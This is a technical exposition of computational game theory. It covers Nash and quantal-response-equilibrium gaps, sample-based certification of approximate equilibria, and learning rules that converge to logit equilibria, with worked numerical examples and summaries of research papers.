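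If the better of two actions has a payoff δ = 0.001 higher than the other, the logit equilibrium at τ = 0.1 plays it with probability 0.5025. The QRE gap is zero and the Nash gap is only 0.0005, yet the player chooses almost at random. The temperature would have to be about 0.0002 for the player to choose the better action 99% of the time. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, the gap, the number of actions and the range of payoffs are not enough to bound the distance to an equilibrium.

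In any fixed game, a small enough Nash gap implies that the profile is close to some Nash equilibrium, by the same compactness argument that proved the limit theorem. How small the gap must be depends on the game. In the one-player game, a gap of ε means that the player uses the worse action with probability ε/δ, so the gap shows that the profile is close to equilibrium only when ε is well below δ.

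A game with several players can have a continuum of strategy profiles that have a small Nash gap but are far from every equilibrium. In Matching Pennies with Pass, Column can pass with any probability in a Nash equilibrium. If Column earns 0.001 for passing, then Column always passes in every equilibrium. But a profile in which both players toss fair coins and Column never passes has a Nash gap of 0.001, and the mixtures in between have gaps no larger than that. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) gives a more elaborate example, starting from a game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. Almost any small change to the payoffs leaves only finitely many equilibria, but every point on the old loop remains an ε-Nash equilibrium of the new game.

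Computing a profile near an actual equilibrium is a different problem from computing one with a small gap. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, study the first problem, whose solutions they call "strong" approximations, for games with three or more players. They prove that estimating just one probability to within some constant below 1/2 of its value in an actual equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether the square roots of some given whole numbers add up to more than another given number. Such an estimate is enough to tell an action that an equilibrium almost always uses from one that it almost never uses. Even placing the estimation problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, would have settled major open questions about numerical computation.

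By contrast, anyone with the payoff vectors can check a Nash gap by finding each player's best action, which is a good reason to design algorithms that reduce this gap. A small gap is enough for a player who is choosing a strategy and cares only about forgone payoff, but an economist who wants to predict how often people will play T must also consider the distance to equilibrium.

### What the QRE gap says about strategies

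The QRE gap does constrain strategies in one respect. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, no probability can differ between two distributions by more than the square root of half their divergence. Every probability in x_i is therefore within

√(R_i / (2τ))

of the softmax response. For Row in the worked certificate the bound is 0.1003, and the actual difference, between 0.6 and 0.5, is 0.1. The Nash gain has no such property, because a player whose actions tie can play any mixture without loss.

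A profile can be close to its own softmax response without being close to a logit equilibrium, because the responses change when the players move. At temperatures high enough for the response map to contract, a profile near its own response must be near the unique logit equilibrium, but at lower temperatures it may not be. In the effort game, the two lower logit equilibria disappear as τ rises past about 0.145. At τ = 0.15, both players choose high effort with probability 0.979 in the only remaining equilibrium. But if both choose it with probability 0.176, each player's softmax response is to choose it with probability 0.184, and the QRE gap is only about 0.00003. An algorithm that stops when the gap is small could therefore stop there, far from the only equilibrium.

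### Zero-sum games are better behaved

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small QRE gap does mean that the profile is near the logit equilibrium. Let (x*, y*) be that equilibrium, (x, y) any other profile, and u Row's expected payoff. Then

R_Row + R_Column ≥ τ [ KL(x, x*) + KL(y, y*) ].

For the proof, note that Row's regularised gain at (x, y) is at least what Row would get by switching to x*, and Column's is at least what Column would get by switching to y*:

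R_Row ≥ u(x*, y) + τH(x*) − u(x, y) − τH(x),

R_Column ≥ −u(x, y*) + τH(y*) + u(x, y) − τH(y).

Adding the lines cancels u(x, y). If we then add and subtract u(x*, y*), the sum on the right becomes

[u(x*, y*) + τH(x*) − u(x, y*) − τH(x)] + [−u(x*, y*) + τH(y*) + u(x*, y) − τH(y)].

The first bracket is the regularised payoff that Row would lose by switching from x* to x while Column stayed at y*. Since x* is the softmax response to y*, this loss is exactly τ KL(x, x*) by the closed form. By the same argument, the second bracket is τ KL(y, y*), which completes the proof.

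The proof also works for the zero-sum networks of earlier sections, because there the two cross totals from the uniqueness proof sum to zero, which replaces the cancellation.

The bound can be loose. In the first section's game, player 1 wins 2 from a match on A and 1 from a match on B, and each player chooses A a third of the time at the Nash equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, each player's regularised gain at that equilibrium is 0.0057, so the bound limits its total KL divergence to the logit equilibrium to 0.113. By Pinsker's inequality, neither player's probability of A then differs by more than 0.24 between the two equilibria. At the logit equilibrium, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.359 and player 2 with probability 0.314, which gives a true divergence of 0.0023.

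The slack is exactly τ KL(x*, s_Row) + τ KL(y*, s_Column), where s_Row and s_Column are the softmax responses to the profile (x, y). We discarded these two terms when we replaced each player's best deviation by x* or y*. In this example they make up 98% of the total. They are large because at a low temperature a small change in one player's strategy greatly changes the other's softmax response.

The bound is also on distance to the logit equilibrium, which may be far from every Nash equilibrium. The game with payoffs 1 and 1 − δ becomes a zero-sum game if we add an opponent who has a single action and loses whatever the player gains. At τ = 0.1, its logit equilibrium still gives the two actions almost equal probability, so a strategy with a tiny QRE gap must be close to an even mix and far from the Nash equilibrium.

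### Why not compute the Nash gap directly?

An analyst who can compute the QRE gap can also compute the Nash gap. Both require the payoff vectors v_i, which take most of the computation in a large game. Given v_i, the Nash gain is its largest entry minus the average payoff u_i(x). The certificate R_i + τH(x_i) equals c_i − u_i(x), and c_i is larger than the largest entry of v_i, so the certificate is always larger than the Nash gain. In the worked example, the exact calculation gives 0.02 and the certificate gives 0.07. When the payoffs are known, the final check on a computed profile should therefore be the Nash gap.

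The QRE gap is useful for getting to that profile, because it is smooth. Fix Column's strategy at q = 0.1 in the running example and vary p. Column's Nash gain is 0.9(1 − 2p) when p is below 1/2 and 0.1(2p − 1) when it is above, so its slope jumps from −1.8 to 0.2 at p = 1/2. That corner is exactly at the Nash equilibrium, and this is typical, since a player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent and so sits at the point where the best action changes. At τ = 0.1, the slope of Column's regularised gain rises continuously between the same two values and passes zero at p = 0.61, close to the logit equilibrium. In general, when the payoff vector v_i changes, R_i changes at the rate s_i − x_i. The Nash gain changes at the same rate with the pure best response in place of s_i, and that jumps. (Taking the largest gain over players still leaves corners, so an algorithm that descends the gap would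 use the sum.)

Gemp and colleagues use a related smooth measure. At a softmax response, v_i(a) − τ log x_i(a) is the same for every action, so they measure how unequal these values are by summing their squared differences from the average. Because the regularised payoff is concave in x_i, R_i is at most √2 times the square root of that sum. In the worked example this bounds the QRE gap by 0.041, about twenty times its actual value of 0.002. They accept the looser bound because sampled play gives unbiased estimates of the squared measure, which matters in the next section.

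Convergence proofs also rely on the QRE gap. In potential games, Cen and colleagues show that each step of their method raises the regularised potential by at least a fixed multiple of the KL divergence between the old and new strategies. The potential is bounded, so the steps must become small on average. A player's strategy barely changes only if it is already close to its softmax response, and the closed form then implies that the QRE gap is small. The last step of the proof uses the certificate to turn the bound on the QRE gap into a bound on the Nash gap.

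*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* applies the same approach to games played over several stages, where actions at one stage can affect the situation at the next. Its bound on the Nash gap has three parts. The first is the sum of the stages' QRE gaps, each calculated as if everyone played the logit equilibrium from then on. The second accounts for how far the players' actual later strategies are from that equilibrium. The third is τ log m per stage, so a five-stage game needs a temperature five times lower than a one-stage game for the same guarantee. In experiments on ten random games with three players, two actions and five stages, lower temperatures led to smaller final Nash gaps but required more updates, with the number of updates roughly inversely proportional to the gap.

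## Can closeness to equilibrium be certified from sampled play?

The certificates in the previous section all start from the payoff vectors v_i, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. A game with n players and m actions each has n·m^n payoffs, one for each player at each of the m^n outcomes. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with about 12.6 billion payoffs, in which seven players each choose one of 21 programs to play the board game Diplomacy for them. Standard software fails on much smaller games. Gemp and colleagues ran seven methods from the Gambit library on a game with four players and 66 actions each, and only an exhaustive search for pure equilibria found any equilibrium within an hour.

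Sampling avoids reading the whole payoff table. We draw one action for each of the other players from their mixed strategies and look up the payoff to each of player i's m actions against that combination. The expected value of the sampled payoff vector is exactly v_i. The difficulty is in estimating the gap from this vector.

### Why the obvious estimate is too high

In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, both players toss fair coins in equilibrium. Row's expected payoff vector is (0, 0), so Row cannot gain by deviating. If we estimate Row's gain from one sampled action of Column's, the sampled payoff vector is (1, −1) when Column plays heads and (−1, 1) when Column plays tails. Either way, the largest entry is 1 and Row's even mix earns 0, so the estimated gain is 1. Averaging many such estimates also gives 1, even though the true gain is 0.

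The estimate also fails to show where the equilibrium lies. If Row's expected payoff at some profile is u, Row's estimated gain averages 1 − u and Column's averages 1 + u. These averages add up to 2 at every profile, so trying to lower the sum does not lead an algorithm toward equilibrium.

The maximum causes the bias. The average of several vectors' largest entries is never less than the largest entry of their average, so sampling can only push the estimated gain up. The QRE gap replaces the maximum with τ log Σ exp(v_i(a)/τ), which is convex too, so its estimate is also too high on average. Uniform play is a logit equilibrium of Matching Pennies at every temperature, so the true QRE gap there is zero, but one sample gives an estimate of τ log cosh(1/τ). Averaging k sampled vectors before computing the gain reduces the bias:

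| Vectors averaged | Nash gain | QRE gain, τ = 1 | QRE gain, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.434 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing helps a lot at τ = 1, but at the low temperatures needed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a single sample is almost as misleading as it is without smoothing.

Sampled responses are distorted in the same way. In an example from the 2021 paper, Row's first action always pays 0, the second pays 1 against L and −2 against R, and the third pays the reverse. If Column tosses a coin, the first action is best, since the others earn −0.5 on average. But against any single sampled action, either the second or the third looks best. The softmax response at τ = 1 plays the first action with probability 0.45, while the average of softmax responses to single samples plays it with probability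 0.26. At τ = 10 both figures are about 0.34. (The paper prints 0.42 for the sampled response at τ = 10, but with these payoffs it cannot exceed 0.35 at any temperature.)

Gemp and colleagues found an obstacle to estimation from sampled play in every earlier measure they examined. Most apply a non-linear step to sampled quantities, either taking a maximum over payoffs or projecting a vector onto the set of mixed strategies. Others let strategies fall outside that set and penalise them for it, which leaves no probability distribution to sample from.

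### A loss that sampling does not bias

Their remedy is the smooth measure from the previous section. It starts from the derivative of the regularised payoff, whose entry for action a, apart from a constant that will drop out, is

g_i(a) = v_i(a) − τ log x_i(a).

Let ḡ_i be the average of these entries over player i's actions. The loss is

L(x) = Σ_i η_i Σ_a (g_i(a) − ḡ_i)²,

where η_i is a positive weight for each player, set to 1 in the examples below. At a positive temperature the loss is zero exactly at the logit equilibria, because only the softmax response makes g_i the same for all of a player's actions.

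A sampled payoff vector gives an unbiased estimate of g_i(a) − ḡ_i, because subtracting an average is a linear operation and the expression involves no maximum. The entropy part needs no sampling, since the player's own probabilities are known.

Squaring a single sample would bring the bias back, because squaring is not linear. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, every sampled vector has squared length 2, while the true value is 0. Gemp and colleagues instead draw two independent samples and multiply them entry by entry. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent with the same distribution, the expected value of Y₁Y₂ is the square of the expected value of Y₁. In Matching Pennies, the products sum to 2 when Column's two sampled actions agree and to −2 when they differ, which averages to zero.

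This takes 2m payoffs per player, or 294 in total for seven players with m = 21 actions each. Sampling the player's own action uniformly as well, and multiplying its payoff by m, reduces the total to 14 but makes the range of possible estimates m² times wider, which is 441 times here.

Even the more careful version is very noisy. At the profile from the worked certificate in the previous section, with p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, Row's part of the loss is 0.0008. One pair of samples gives 40.1 if Column plays L both times, −4.7 if Column plays L once, and 0.54 if Column never does. The standard deviation is 4.5, so bringing the standard error down to 0.0008 by averaging separate pairs would take about 30 million pairs. A much better method is to collect two batches, average the payoff vectors within each, and multiply the two averages. The result is still unbiased, and batches of about 13,000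 are enough.

### From the loss to the Nash gap

Gemp and colleagues prove that

Nash gap of x ≤ τ log(Π_i m_i) + √(2n / min_i η_i) · √L(x).

The first term bounds the error from using a logit equilibrium in place of a Nash equilibrium, loosely, by summing all the players' entropy terms. The second term bounds the QRE gap. As the previous section noted, each player's regularised gain is at most √2 times the length of the vector g_i − ḡ_i, where √2 is the largest distance between two mixed strategies. The sum of the n players' lengths is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares, and dividing by the smallest η_i accounts for the weights.

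At the profile with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, L is 0.00102. The bound is 0.139 + 0.064 = 0.20, while the true Nash gap is 0.02.

Without the entropy term, the loss can be zero only where each player's actions all have the same expected payoff, so it misses pure equilibria. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Gemp and colleagues use, defecting always pays exactly 1 more than cooperating, so the unregularised loss is the same at every profile and cannot identify mutual defection as the equilibrium. With entropy, all logit equilibria give every action positive probability, and at a low temperature one lies close to mutual defection.

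### How the loss performs

The main experiment used four games also used in the 2021 paper. One is a modified version of a game by Lloyd Shapley, with two players and three actions, in which the best responses form a cycle. Another, from the GAMUT collection of test games, has six players with five actions each. The other two are versions of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. One has four players and 66 actions, and the other has three players and 286 actions.

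Gemp and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent on the loss with two widely used learning rules, regret matching and follow-the-regularised-leader, and with the 2021 method, ADIDAS, which descends the biased gap while lowering the temperature step by step. They tried learning rates from 0.001 to 100 and reported the best setting.

Gradient descent did very well on Shapley's game, where the loss is bowl-shaped, and was competitive overall. In Blotto it reached a low Nash gap but stalled above zero. The paper attributes this to saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but curves downwards in some directions. To confirm this, it examines the curvature after 10,000 steps with exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot fully explain the stall. These runs all used τ = 0, so they test the unbiased loss but not the entropy term.

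A separate analysis suggests that saddle points are the usual obstacle. Gemp and colleagues built small games from six randomly drawn policies for each of several well-known games, set τ = 0.1, and searched for points where the gradient vanishes. At points with larger Nash gaps, the loss tended to curve downwards in more directions. A search that stalls far from equilibrium can therefore usually still reduce the loss, though it may take a long time to find a direction that does so.

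In the seven-player example, the game is symmetric, every player has two actions, and the search covers only profiles in which everyone plays the first action with the same probability. The true Nash gap falls to zero at five such profiles. The unregularised loss finds the four mixed equilibria but misses the pure one. Adding the entropy term lets the loss find all five.

When all the others play the first action, a player's payoff is 0.099 from the first action and 0 from the second. Everyone playing the first action is therefore an exact equilibrium, but with τ = 0 the bound there is 7 × 0.099 = 0.69. At τ = 0.01 there is a logit equilibrium in which each player uses the second action about once in 20,000 plays, and there the loss is zero and the bound is 0.049.

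The search in that example used a bandit method that estimates the loss at points on a mesh, with ten samples each time, and refines the mesh where the loss looks low. Unlike gradient descent, it has a proven rate of convergence to a global minimum, if every logit equilibrium is isolated in a suitable sense. But without the symmetry, the proven error bound in a game of this size shrinks only as roughly the 18th root of the number of evaluations, so halving it would take about 260,000 times as many.

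### Less noisy estimators

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, replaced the product of two samples with a single sample. Gradient descent needs an unbiased estimate of the gradient but makes no use of the value of the loss. Their Nash Advantage Loss therefore has a gradient that is simple to estimate. For player i's action a, it is the negative of

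g_i(a) − Σ_b x̂_i(b) g_i(b),

where x̂_i is any reference strategy. This is zero for every action exactly when g_i is constant, which Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, point out is also where the 2023 loss reaches its minimum. Meng and colleagues found much faster convergence than with other algorithms. Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)* (2025) lists Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice among the test games and puts the largest reduction in variance at six orders of magnitude.

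Despite this gain, following the gradient need not decrease any fixed function. Subtracting the same number from every action does not affect a move between mixed strategies, so the players are all climbing their own regularised payoffs at the same time. Convergence therefore depends on how such learning behaves, which the next section covers. The value of the loss also does not measure distance from equilibrium, since it is zero at every profile if the reference strategy is the player's current one.

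Zhuang and colleagues extend the method to games whose actions are too numerous to list. Their example is a fugitive choosing a path through a city's roads while police choose which roads to block. A neural network picks the path one junction at a time, and the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities at each step. They prove that the loss keeps its form under this representation.

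*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses payoffs that a model has estimated from data, and adjusts the regularised gap so that errors in the estimates affect it only at higher order. *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (2024) treats the equilibrium conditions as a system of polynomial equations and solves them through a series of eigendecompositions instead of minimising a loss.

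### What a finite sample can certify

A certificate has to hold for the samples actually drawn, so an unbiased estimate is not enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, if T independent observations lie in a range of width r, then with probability at least 1 − δ their true mean exceeds their sample average by at most r√(ln(1/δ)/(2T)). Gemp and colleagues note that we can add this margin to the estimated loss before taking the square root in their bound.

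In Matching Pennies with payoffs rescaled to 0 and 1, each pair of samples at the exact equilibrium gives an estimated loss between −1 and 1. With 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.024. Even if the estimate is exactly zero, the second term of the bound is 2√0.024, or about 0.31. Because the loss is under a square root, halving this term takes sixteen times as many samples.

The temperature contributes the other error, τ log 4. To certify a Nash gap of 0.1 with half allotted to each error, we need τ = 0.036 and about 15 million pairs. Lowering the temperature further leaves more room for sampling error but makes the loss harder to minimise, because the entropy term is steep where an action's probability is close to zero. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, one term in Gemp and colleagues' bound on the slope rises from about 9,000 at τ = 0.1 to 97 million at τ = 0.05.

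For a profile that is already fixed, estimating the payoff vectors and computing the Nash gain directly takes far less work. In the same game, 10,000 sampled vectors per player put all four entries within 0.016 of their true values, with 95% confidence. Each player's Nash gain is then within 0.032 of the estimate, with no temperature term. The estimate's upward bias is safe because it tends to overstate the gain, and the margin already covers it.

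The margin of error grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For seven players with 21 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws estimate each Nash gain to within 0.042, using about 1.5 million of the 12.6 billion payoffs. The draws must be fresh, because a profile found by search will look better than it is on the samples the search used. The unbiased loss is therefore more useful for finding a profile than for certifying one.

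Sometimes the analyst sees only the players' actions, not their mixed strategies. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (2013) proves that if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, the observed frequencies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability after a number of rounds proportional to log n + log m. Halving the chance of failure takes another 8 ln 2/ε² rounds, or about 555 at ε = 0.1.

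The payoffs may also be uncertain, for example when each is the average of many simulator runs. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) calculates how many runs are needed to estimate every payoff to within ε, so that any equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true one. This guarantee no longer holds if even one payoff is badly estimated, including the payoff of an outcome that never occurs.

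Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, avoid this for two players by weighting each error by the probability that the opponent plays the corresponding action. The analyst must simulate all of each player's strategies, but only against those the opponent uses in the computed equilibrium. If each player has 100 strategies and uses five, the analyst simulates 975 of the 10,000 pairs. On three synthetic games, including a Blotto game, the weighted bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard bound.

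Such savings are not always possible in games with several moves and hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, show how to certify an approximate equilibrium after exploring only part of such a game, but also prove that some families of these games have no small certificates.

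## How are logit equilibria computed, and do learning players reach them?

An analyst can find a logit equilibrium by solving the logit conditions numerically or by letting simulated players adjust their strategies until they settle. The second approach also models how real players might reach an equilibrium. In the running example, repeated softmax responses converge at τ = 1 but stop converging below about τ = 0.6. At τ = 0.5, Row ends up alternating between playing T 99.8% and 60% of the time, and Column between playing L 12% and 40% of the time. Both keep overshooting the logit equilibrium, which is p = 0.861, q = 0.191 at that temperature.

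### Following the path

The principal branch runs from uniform play, at precision λ = 0, to a Nash equilibrium. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* proposed computing that equilibrium by following the branch numerically. Gambit, a free software library for game theory, does this with a predictor-corrector method.

The predictor differentiates the logit conditions to find the curve's direction at the current point, then takes a short straight step in that direction. The step lands slightly off the curve, and the corrector returns to it using Newton's method, which repeatedly solves linear approximations to the equations. At λ = 1, for example, Row's log odds on T rise at a rate of 0.309 per unit of λ and Column's log odds on L fall at a rate of 0.846. A straight step to λ = 1.1 gives p = 0.8965 and q = 0.2949, which the corrector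 adjusts to the equilibrium values p = 0.8955 and q = 0.2952.

At each step, Gambit moves a chosen distance along the curve, initially 0.03, instead of raising λ by a fixed amount. A solver that kept raising λ would fail, or land on a different branch, wherever the principal branch turns back. Gambit lengthens the next step by up to 10% if the corrector converges quickly and shortens it if the corrector converges slowly.

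The computation stops when the largest regret, which is the Nash gap, falls below a chosen fraction of the payoff range (10⁻⁸ by default). In the running example the range is 9, and at low temperatures the gap is about 0.22τ, so the method stops at a λ of about 2.4 million. Getting there from λ = 10 takes only about 130 steps, because the curve is almost straight over that stretch and each step is 10% longer than the last.

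A separate difficulty is that some probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. On the principal branch of the stag hunt at τ = 0.001, for example, each hunter plays stag with a probability of about e^(−3000). In *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, Turocy (2010) avoids this by working with the logarithms of the probabilities. The paper covers games played in stages, with a separate softmax at every decision point. The limits of its equilibria are sequential equilibria, a refinement that requires sensible choices even at decision points that play never reaches.

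Path-following needs the derivatives of all the payoffs, and each Newton step solves a system with as many unknowns as there are actions. Turocy's practical limit of about 100 strategies reflects these demands. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) wanted reference solutions for several small dice and card games, but Gambit had difficulty with the two largest, Liar's Dice with 8,176 positions and Leduc poker with 9,300.

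Games played in stages grow especially fast when we write them in normal form, because a strategy is then a complete plan for every decision point. A player with 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 plans but only 41 sequences of actions. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, works with the sequences and proves that the solutions of this smaller system correspond to the logit equilibria of the full normal form. The tests so far cover three small games.

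Hou's path can also start from any profile that uses every action. The softmax then multiplies each exponential by the action's starting probability. With an arbitrarily small random adjustment to the equations, the path still ends at a Nash equilibrium, but which one can depend on the starting profile. In the stag hunt, the path from uniform play ends at hare, while the path that starts with both hunters playing stag 90% of the time ends at stag, because stag is the better action from the beginning and its probability only rises.

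### A learning rule

Players who know only their own payoffs cannot follow a curve, but they can use the entropy-regularised multiplicative-weights update:

new x_i(a) is proportional to x_i(a)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η v_i(a)).

The learning rate η is between 0 and 1/τ. Each player computes the right-hand side for every action and divides by the total. Since exp(ηv) is exp(v/τ) raised to the power ητ, the new strategy is a weighted geometric average of the old strategy and the softmax response, with weights 1 − ητ and ητ. When η = 1/τ, the player switches to the softmax response at once, and a smaller η moves the player part of the way. The rule leaves a profile that gives every action positive probability unchanged exactly when the profile is a logit equilibrium.

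Take the running example at τ = 1 with η = 0.5, and let both players start with an even mix. Row's payoffs are 4.5 and 0.5, so the weights are

√0.5 · exp(2.25) = 6.71 for T and √0.5 · exp(0.25) = 0.91 for B,

and Row's new probability of T is 0.881. Column's actions tie, so Column stays at q = 0.5. The second step gives p = 0.953 and q = 0.406, because Column now responds to Row's frequent use of T. After six steps the players are at p = 0.904, q = 0.303, close to the equilibrium at 0.894 and 0.313.

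The approach is a spiral. When Row plays T too often, Column drops L, then Row drops T, and so on round the equilibrium. Near it, in suitably scaled log odds, each step multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by

√((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²), where ω² = 20 p(1 − p) q(1 − q).

The first term is the inward pull of entropy, and the second is the outward drift that arises because each player reacts to the opponent's previous strategy. Without entropy the factor is √(1 + η²ω²), which is above 1, so the players spiral outwards however slowly they learn. With entropy, the distance shrinks for any η below 2τ/(τ² + ω²). But at low temperatures even the best η shrinks it by a fraction of only about τ²/(2ω²) per step, so lowering τ tenfold makes learning about a hundred times slower.

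### Fast convergence in zero-sum games

Cen and colleagues remove most of this slowness for two-player zero-sum games. They begin with an ideal version of the rule in which each player responds to the opponent's *next* strategy. The KL divergence from the logit equilibrium then falls by a factor of 1 − ητ at every step, whatever the size of the game. Players can't run this rule because each player's next strategy depends on the other's, but they can approximate it with a trial step. Each player computes the strategy the ordinary update would give, works out payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy, and then updates from the original strategy using those payoffs.

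They prove that the trial-step rule keeps the same factor, 1 − ητ, for any η up to 1/(τ + 2M), where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. Convergence by a constant factor per step is called linear because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. A second version, the optimistic update, reuses the payoffs from the previous trial, so it needs one payoff evaluation per step instead of two, but its learning rate is roughly half as large.

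With payoffs between −1 and 1, τ = 0.01 and 100 actions per player, their bound guarantees a divergence below one millionth after about 3,200 steps from uniform play, or about 3,400 steps with a million actions per player. In their simulations on random games with 100 actions per player, the two versions were almost indistinguishable, and both converged faster at higher temperatures.

The running example becomes zero-sum if we multiply Column's payoffs by 5 and add constants that do not affect anyone's choice. Column's temperature is then five times Row's, which the theorem allows. The table gives the number of steps needed to cut a small error tenfold near the equilibrium.

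| τ | Plain update, best η | With a trial step, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 207 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 20,700 | 15 |

The last column shows faster convergence than the theorem guarantees because it uses a larger η than the theorem allows and describes only behaviour near the equilibrium. Starting from uniform play, the theorem guarantees a close approximation to the logit equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/τ, up to logarithmic factors. Setting τ in proportion to ε therefore gives an ε-Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε steps. Unlike earlier analyses of optimistic updates without entropy regularization, this one does not require the Nash equilibrium to be unique.

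A player can also use the optimistic rule against an opponent who plays arbitrarily. The player's performance is usually measured by regret, the extra payoff they would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the learning rate decreases suitably over time, regret in the regularised game grows only like log T over T rounds. In the original game, with τ chosen to suit T, regret grows like √(T log T), so average regret per round tends to zero.

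### Reaching Nash without a tiny temperature

Sokota and colleagues analyse a simpler rule, magnetic mirror descent, in which a penalty of τ times the KL divergence pulls each player towards a reference strategy called the magnet. With a uniform magnet, the penalty is the entropy bonus and the rule is the plain update with learning rate η/(1 + ητ). They prove linear convergence in zero-sum games if η is at most τ/L², where L is again the size of the largest payoff. At the largest permitted η, each step divides the divergence by 1 + τ²/L², so the number of steps is proportional to 1/τ², as in the middle column of the table. The rule's advantage is that it needs no trial step. It converged exponentially on four payoff matrices from a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, as did the two rules of Cen and colleagues.

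At a fixed temperature with a uniform magnet, all these rules stop at the logit equilibrium. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the Nash gap settles at 0.022 however long the players continue. One remedy is to lower τ in stages, for example by halving it each time and starting from the profile where the last stage ended. If the number of steps in a stage is proportional to 1/τ, each stage takes twice as many steps as the one before, so all the earlier stages together take no more steps than the final one. Lowering τ in stages also means the analyst does not have to choose ε in advance.

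The other remedy keeps the temperature constant and moves the magnet. The KL penalty has zero slope at the magnet, so it does not pull on a player who is already there. So if a profile gives every action positive probability and is an equilibrium of the penalized game with itself as the magnet, it is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the running example, with τ fixed at 1 and the magnet moved to each new equilibrium once the players reach it, the successive equilibria (p, q) are (0.894, 0.313), (0.938, 0.159), (0.922, 0.075) and (0.865, 0.038). They spiral in to the Nash equilibrium at (0.5, 0.1), and near it each move of the magnet cuts the distance by 17%.

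Sokota and colleagues tried both remedies on four small games with hidden information. Both did as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving poker, though an improved version, CFR+, did best. The *NashDreamer* researchers (2026), who developed a method for training agents on games of this kind, knew of no convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with either a falling temperature or a moving magnet.

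### Networks and potential games

Fast convergence extends to the zero-sum networks described earlier. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* applies the optimistic update to games with N players and H stages. The players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in about N²H³ log m / ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem sets τ = ε/(2H log m), and each stage's QRE gap then falls exponentially.

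The learning rate η in the theorem is 1/(16N²H), which is 1/720 with N = 3 players and H = 5 stages. At temperature τ = 0.001, a gap that shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step takes about 720,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. The experiments therefore ran for 20 million steps at that temperature, compared with 200,000 at τ = 0.1. The final Nash gaps matched those of a method that solves the stages one at a time, starting from the last. The players in this setting know the payoffs and see one another's current strategies.

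In potential games the plain update works without a trial step, because each step raises the regularised potential. It converges at the slower rate given earlier, taking about 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. Cen and colleagues show in their paper on these games that the number of actions affects the bound only through logarithms. The bound grows no faster than the square root of the number of players, and if all players have the same payoffs, it does not grow with the number of players at all.

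The guarantee is only that learners reach some logit equilibrium, and which one depends on where they start. In the game where two players earn 1 by matching, players who start by mixing evenly expect the same payoff from every action. They therefore never change their probabilities, even at temperatures where leaning toward the same action would raise the regularised potential. In the stag hunt at τ = 0.25, two hunters who start with the same probability of stag end at 0.972 if that probability is above 0.867 and at the hare equilibrium if it is below. Learners can therefore settle at an equilibrium that is not on the principal branch.

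### When learning fails

For games without special structure, Sun and colleagues' guarantee for the plain update requires payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ above twice the total number of actions. Under these conditions, if there are two players with two actions each, every probability in the logit equilibrium lies between 0.47 and 0.53. In their simulations on random three-player games, the system failed to converge with little or no entropy regularization. With more, it converged, though the QRE gap sometimes rose along the way. With still more, the gap fell steadily.

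The threshold is much higher than it needs to be. It depends on the number of actions because the proof bounds the total change in a strategy by the number of actions times the largest change in any one probability. We can avoid that step. Write each strategy as the softmax, at temperature 1, of a vector of scores θ_i, so that the update becomes

new θ_i = (1 − ητ) θ_i + η v_i.

Suppose every player's scores are within d of their equilibrium values, ignoring constants added to all of a player's scores. The absolute errors in each strategy's probabilities then add up to at most d. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each opponent's errors change a player's expected payoffs by at most d/2. With n players, the new scores are therefore within

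(1 − ητ) d + η (n − 1) d/2

of equilibrium, which is less than d whenever τ is above (n − 1)/2.

For two players the condition is τ > 1/2, for any number of actions. No lower threshold works for all two-player games, because the matching game has more than one logit equilibrium whenever τ < 1/2. For the three-player games in the simulations, the condition is τ > 1 instead of τ > 24. The guarantee is also informative in small games, because when each player has two actions, a logit equilibrium at τ = 0.5 has a Nash gap of at most 0.14.

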